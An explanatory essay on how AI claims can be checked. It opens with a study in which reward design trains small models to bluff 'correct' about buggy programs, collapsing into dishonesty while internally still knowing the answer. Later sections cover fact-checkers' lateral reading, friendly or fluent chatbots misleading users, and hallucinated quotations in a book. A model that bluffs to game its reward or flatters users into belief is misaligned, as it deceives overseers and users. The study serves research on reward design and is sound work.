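A reward can teach a model to bluff even if every check the grader performs is accurate. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) consider a model that reads a program and calls it "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails. One of their programs should compute the nth term of an arithmetic progression but uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. For a first term of 1 and a step of 2, it gives the fifth term as 7 instead of 9. Anyone can confirm this bug by running the program on that input, but no number of tests can confirm that a program is correct.

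The model gets a reward of b whenever it answers "correct", whether or not the program is correct. It gets r for answering "buggy" with an input that reveals the bug, and nothing for answering "buggy" without one. If the program has a bug, the model can always get b by bluffing that it is correct. An honest attempt to find a revealing input succeeds with probability p, so its average reward is pr.

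Since training reinforces answers that earn more than the average for the same question, honest attempts gain ground only if pr is greater than b, or

p × r/b > 1.

With a success rate of 0.66, r must be more than about 1.5 times b for training to favour an honest attempt. If b is 1 and r is 1.2, an honest attempt earns 0.79 on average, so training favours the bluff. If r is 2, the average rises to 1.32.

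Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Besides programs, they used logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In these puzzles, the reward is b for "derivable" without a valid proof, and r for "underivable" with a correct list of everything that does follow. They measured honesty as the share of buggy programs that the model labels buggy, or of underivable statements that it labels underivable. In a third test, on school maths, the model received the guaranteed reward for "I don't know". The rule then gives the same threshold for answering as the error penalty described earlier, and a collapse means that the model stops trying to answer.

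No run with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as honesty of 20% or less. Some runs just below 1 also avoided collapse, because practice raised the success rate. They call this a race between attempts getting better and bluffs crowding them out. To test the explanation, they compared the normal reward with a "lottery" that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. On the easier logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, honesty under the normal reward fell in all four runs but then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which took the ratio above 1. All four lottery runs collapsed. Checking the certificates therefore helps partly because it rewards the model for getting better at producing them.

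Learning to answer "correct" on programs without bugs, where it is the right answer, makes the model more likely to answer "correct" everywhere. The full condition for a single training step to increase honesty is p × r/b > 1 + κ, where κ measures this effect and p gives more weight to cases in which the model could still give either verdict. The effect is strong at first and fades once the model reliably answers "correct" on the bug-free programs. Runs with a ratio slightly above 1 therefore became less honest before they recovered, and on programs honesty fell almost to zero.

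A very high reward for "buggy" also causes errors, because it pulls models too far toward that answer. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements before training that these errors would start at a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, their two code models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about as many as before. At 3, the shares fell to 45% and 52%. Both models found more than 85% of the bugs at that ratio, so a developer who counted only bugs found would have missed this drop.

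They suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, a reward of 1.39 times b gives a ratio of only 0.92 at a success rate of 0.66. Models trained with this reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honesty and ended between 20% and 47%. A model first trained with a reward for valid certificates alone had a success rate of 0.77, at which the 1.39b reward gives a ratio of 1.07. Its honesty never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%.

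Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the model's hidden states before the reinforcement learning began and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. It still separated derivable statements from underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the models still represented the distinction internally even though they had stopped reporting it. Using the probe as a lie detector would require fresh labelled examples to set a new cut-off, because the scores of the underivable statements had moved towards "derivable". With the original cut-off, the probe labelled 55% to 98% of them as derivable. The probe was tested only on the easier puzzles.

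The threshold is a useful warning about reward design, but its exact position is uncertain. Each code result comes from a single run, and the experiments on programs show only that the threshold lies between 0.95 and 2. Nobody has tested it on large models or open-ended claims.

### Claims that no program can check

Nearly all the successes so far come from mathematics and code, where a program or an expert can supply reliable labels. Optimists expect the skill to carry over to other fields, because looking for a missing case or an unsupported step is useful in any argument. Several results suggest that training can teach such general habits. Practice in judging solutions made models better at solving problems, and solutions written for a small verifier were easier for people to check. Shao and colleagues' verifier worked on ordinary prose, with experts' scores instead of an answer key. In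 principle, experts could score legal or medical arguments the same way.

Sceptics argue that training works best where someone can check the answer and reward it, and that progress has been fastest there. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy holds a similar view. He says models can now restructure whole codebases but still make mistakes on simple everyday questions.

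Both arguments are mostly about doing tasks, and a model could be poor at writing research papers but good at finding mistakes in them. The sceptics' explanation still applies to verifiers, because training a model to give verdicts also requires labels. Labels for recalled facts exist wherever there is a good source, but learning to look for errors doesn't give a verifier facts such as the year Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize. Many forecasts and judgments have no agreed label, so training on them has to rely on graders such as those in the rubric study.

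That study comes closest to a direct test, and its results support both sides. With the strong grader, the model kept improving on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions. With the weak grader, it peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain. But when strong judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong grader. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less relevant. The rubrics mostly listed things to include, so adding another claim could earn credit, while a false claim that no rubric point mentioned carried no penalty.

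## How people check claims, and what helps them

When no program or trained model can settle a claim, a person has to judge it, and some people are much better at this than others. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, compared 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with PhDs and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. The participants thought aloud while evaluating live websites, and could open new tabs and search for anything.

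One task was to compare articles about school bullying on the websites of two American organizations, with up to five minutes for each. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional association of pediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away in 2002 in protest at the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples. The College's website looks professional, and its article, written by a medical doctor, has an abstract and references.

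In another task, participants evaluated an article on minimumwage.com, which argues that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site names the Employment Policies Institute as its sponsor and describes it as a nonprofit that sponsors nonpartisan research. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute. Participants who had not reached the institute's website after five minutes got a hint that someone else was paying for the site and three more minutes to find out who.

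In the table, the scores for conclusions run from 0 (wrong) to 2 (specific and correct). The times are averages over the people who left the page or found the firm.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions about the College | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Conclusions about the Academy | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Time before leaving the College's first page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
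| Found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Time taken to find it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College's site.

One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before he searched for the organization's name and read its Wikipedia entry. When he returned to the article, he noticed its advice that "no group should be singled out" and understood that this was partly about gay pupils. He said he would never have known that from the article alone. Wineburg and McGrew use the term "lateral reading" for leaving a page after a quick look to find out what others say about it. Most historians and students read "vertically", staying on the site and judging it by its contents. Seven of the ten historians commented on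 the article's references, which they took as a sign of reliability.

The study was small, and its scoring rewarded people for finding out who was behind a site, which is part of a fact-checker's job. It shows that lateral reading is a fast way to find that out, but someone who wants to know whether higher wages reduce employment would still have to look at the economic evidence.

Two of the historians also left the pages quickly and did well, so the habit isn't limited to fact-checkers. McGrew later found that 11th-grade students got better at investigating a website's source after they learned the fact-checkers' tactics, according to the University of Maryland. But readers who leave the page also need some skill at searching. One historian typed the name of minimumwage.com with a space in the middle, got a page of results from the organization she was investigating, and returned to the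 site having learned nothing more about it.

### Fact-checkers and the three machine approaches

Lateral reading most resembles checking claims against outside evidence, but fact-checkers examine the source before the claim. Automated systems such as FActScore usually treat their source as reliable and check only whether it supports the claim. This works when the source is Wikipedia, but fails with one like the small website that led ChatGPT to put a Georgia address in the wrong congressional district.

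The historians' approach was closer to checking the reasoning step by step. Careful reading is enough to check a mathematical proof, because everything the reader needs is on the page. The College's article cited real journals and read like a scientific paper, but readers couldn't learn from it how other pediatricians regarded the College.

A model's uncertainty estimate comes from the source being checked, like a website's own "About" page. One fact-checker read the Employment Policies Institute's description of itself, called it "profoundly not helpful" and searched for what others had written. A model's uncertainty can still help people decide what to check first. They need a way to choose because 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain claims worth checking, according to a 2025 study by Joko and colleagues.

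Chatbots also make lateral reading harder. A reader can look up who owns a website, but a chatbot's answer may combine several websites with what the model learned in training. The reader has to look up the claim itself or investigate the sources the chatbot cites.

### How often people open the sources

Few people open the sources cited in AI summaries during everyday searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes the browsing logs of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. Users clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without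 one.

Some of these differences may come from the kinds of searches involved, because Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches. A low click rate isn't always a problem, since many searches are about things that hardly matter. The logs don't show how often people would check an answer if they had a reason to get it right.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, showed them a chatbot's answer to each, and offered a small reward for accuracy. One question was which animals, other than primates, were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The chatbot gave some participants the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins, and told others it was Asian elephants. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. A button below the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension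 recorded which pages people visited.

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Whether someone checked depended mainly on the person, and people who trusted chatbots checked much less. The chatbot's accuracy had no measurable effect, so participants were about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. They hardly ever used the links that the chatbot provided, which made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened. (Pew's 1% is a share of search visits, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

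Checking didn't always help. Participants who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but the effect was clear only when the chatbot had been right, so consulting a second AI mostly stopped people from abandoning a correct answer.

This result depends on the choice of questions. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which web sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results, so a quick search could lead people to the same mistake. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), searching online also made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

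Professional fact-checkers search more selectively. When one looked up the Employment Policies Institute, she scanned the short extracts on Google's results page, skipped the first four results and picked one that described the institute as a front group. She then followed that page's citation to a news report to confirm that claim.

### Fluent, friendly and wrong

People who don't look anything up have to judge an answer by how it reads. In a test by communication scientists at Radboud University, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers (*ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*).

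Users who rated the two chatbots equally may have noticed the eloquent one's errors but marked it up for style about as much as they marked it down for the errors. Anyone who uses such a rating to decide what to believe would still trust both chatbots equally.

Friendliness has a similar effect. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the participants saw answers that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words. The facts and links were the same as in the neutral version. When the chatbot was wrong, the friendly style roughly doubled the odds that a participant agreed with it, after adjusting for other factors. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it fell just short of statistical significance. Friendliness therefore seems to make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong.

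Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that giving users verification tools made them more sceptical. Scepticism helps only if people apply it to the wrong answers. Any signal, like a machine verifier, should therefore be judged by whether it lowers the share of wrong answers that people accept without also lowering the share of right ones.

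### Numbers, hedges and warnings

The simplest signal of whether to trust a claim is the model's confidence, shown as a percentage. In a 2020 experiment, before the current chatbots, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores made users' trust match the system's reliability more closely but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Even when the scores are well calibrated, readers can't tell which of the answers marked 80% are wrong, so they still have to check them.

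Most chatbots don't show a numerical confidence level, so users have to infer the model's confidence from its wording. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in the same answers. Users who saw the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. A model can therefore have a fairly good internal estimate of its accuracy and still leave users overconfident.

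Hedges such as "I think" or "maybe" could close this gap if they match the model's actual uncertainty. In a small student experiment at Aalborg University, 24 participants asked a chatbot 20 yes-or-no questions and found its answers more credible when it wrote "I'm sure that…" than when it wrote "I think maybe…". Because people respond to this wording, hedges can mislead them when they don't match the model's uncertainty, which is often the case without the kind of calibration training described earlier.

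In a study of 419 people, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found that a general warning about chatbot mistakes lowered the perceived accuracy of hallucinated text but not of genuine text. Such a warning contains no information about which answers are wrong. Presumably the readers could already see that something was off in the hallucinated text, and the warning made them take their doubts more seriously. If so, a warning can't help with an error that shows no sign of being one, such as a wrong but plausible date.

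### Explanations and written reasoning

Explanations may help people more than a confidence score does, because a reader can examine them. *Large language models help humans verify truthfulness except when they are convincingly wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether they help. People who checked claims with help from ChatGPT were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages, and about as accurate overall. But when ChatGPT was wrong, its explanations made people less accurate.

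Reasoning models give readers much more text to examine. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this text helps people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. They gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

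There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
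| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell which are right. Their figures support this only in part. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and the same share of the wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more of both right and wrong answers.

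People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, about seven points below the group that saw no explanation. But each percentage in the first two columns comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. The experiment is too small to establish which kind of explanation works best.

All these aids were weak for people who couldn't do the problems themselves. Every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. Even participants who saw arguments on both sides accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 67.7% of right ones. If an answer was equally likely to be right or wrong, their acceptance raised the odds that it was right to only 1.44 to 1 (67.7 ÷ 46.9). The imperfect machine verifier in the earlier calculation raised the same even odds to 2.25 to 1.

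Participants were also poor judges of what had helped them. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding the answer in 83% of cases and the full reasoning in 57%. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). Developers who revise explanations based on what users say is helpful could easily make them more persuasive without making them more useful.

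Readers do no better at judging the reasoning itself. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning and asked people how much they trusted it. Trust depended mostly on whether people agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed more also detected fewer errors and often missed omissions.

A competent reader could find the bad step in a flawed argument, but many people ask chatbots for help because they lack that competence. Seeing the argument therefore protects readers less in practice than in principle. Arguments against an answer may help these people more, because an objection directs them to a specific step. They may be able to check that step, for example whether a solution used the right formula, even if they couldn't have found the problem themselves.

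### Sources and explained disagreements

Sources helped people more than explanations did in the one direct comparison. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources, and inconsistencies that people could see, made them rely less on wrong answers. The questions were about general knowledge, so people had a better chance of judging the answers than they would on an engineering exam.

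Sources help only if people look at them properly. A list of citations can reassure people when it shouldn't, as it did the historians who praised the College's references.

When sources disagree, a system can say where. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a system called CLUE to do this. It gives a model a claim and two or three passages of evidence, then works in three steps:

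1. It computes the model's uncertainty from the probabilities of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.
2. It finds pairs of phrases from the claim and the passages that were important to the verdict, and a language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. The model writes an explanation of its uncertainty that refers to the three most important pairs.

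Suppose a language model claims that a vitamin shortens colds and says it is 60% confident. The reader can't check the claim from that number alone. If the model explains that one trial found an effect in children and another found none in adults, the reader can look up the trials.

Sun and colleagues had 12 people rank three explanations for each of 40 claims. Two explanations came from different versions of CLUE, and one came from a model that was simply asked to point out conflicts in the evidence. CLUE's explanations ranked first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality, compared with 28% and 33% for the simpler method.

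These results are weaker than they look. The figures for each criterion add up to about 100%, so they evidently combine the two versions of CLUE. CLUE produced two of the three explanations, so it would come first 67% of the time if people ranked them at random. The result for overall quality is therefore no better than chance, and the advantage in helpfulness is small. The study also measured only which explanations people preferred, not whether CLUE helps them judge claims correctly, and the exam experiment showed that the two can differ widely.

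The explanations may not give the real reason for the model's uncertainty either. Sun and colleagues tested this by inserting random words into the input and measuring how much each one changed the uncertainty. CLUE's explanations were slightly more likely to mention the words that had a large effect (a correlation of 0.10 at best), while the simpler method's explanations were slightly less likely to. A reader can still use such an explanation if the sources disagree in the way it describes.

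Some evidence suggests that people want a model's uncertainty explained. In a 2026 study by Warren and colleagues, people judged such explanations more helpful than a verdict with a number. Nobody has yet tested whether explaining conflicts helps people judge claims more accurately than giving numbers or hedges does.

### Invented quotations in a book about truth

Even a professional check can fail if it doesn't cover the kind of error a model makes. The filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude to research *The Future of Truth*, his book about how AI affects truth, which came out on 12 May 2026. He says he marked the information that came from AI in his notes and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher.

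Five days after publication, the *New York Times* asked him about several quotations that seemed false or misattributed. He confirmed the next evening that AI had hallucinated them. The journalist Kara Swisher and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett both objected to words the book attributed to them. Some of the words in a quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre were invented, although he said they didn't misrepresent his views.

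Rosenbaum said the fact-checking had worked "incredibly effectively, but not a hundred percent". Kyle Orland, who interviewed him for *Ars Technica*, suggested a more specific explanation, which is that fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author has copied quotations word for word. That assumption was reasonable when authors copied quotations from a page or a recording, but a language model can put quotation marks around words that have no source.

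The quotations could be checked, since *Wired*'s editors said they had verified every one in the excerpt of the book they published. Rosenbaum now expects that books researched with AI will be required to trace each quotation back to where it first appeared. One of the errors shows why the checker has to open the cited source. The book quoted the data journalist Meredith Broussard and cited her book *Artificial Unintelligence*, but she had said the words in a radio interview. A fact-checker who only asked her whether the quotation was genuine could have missed the mistake.
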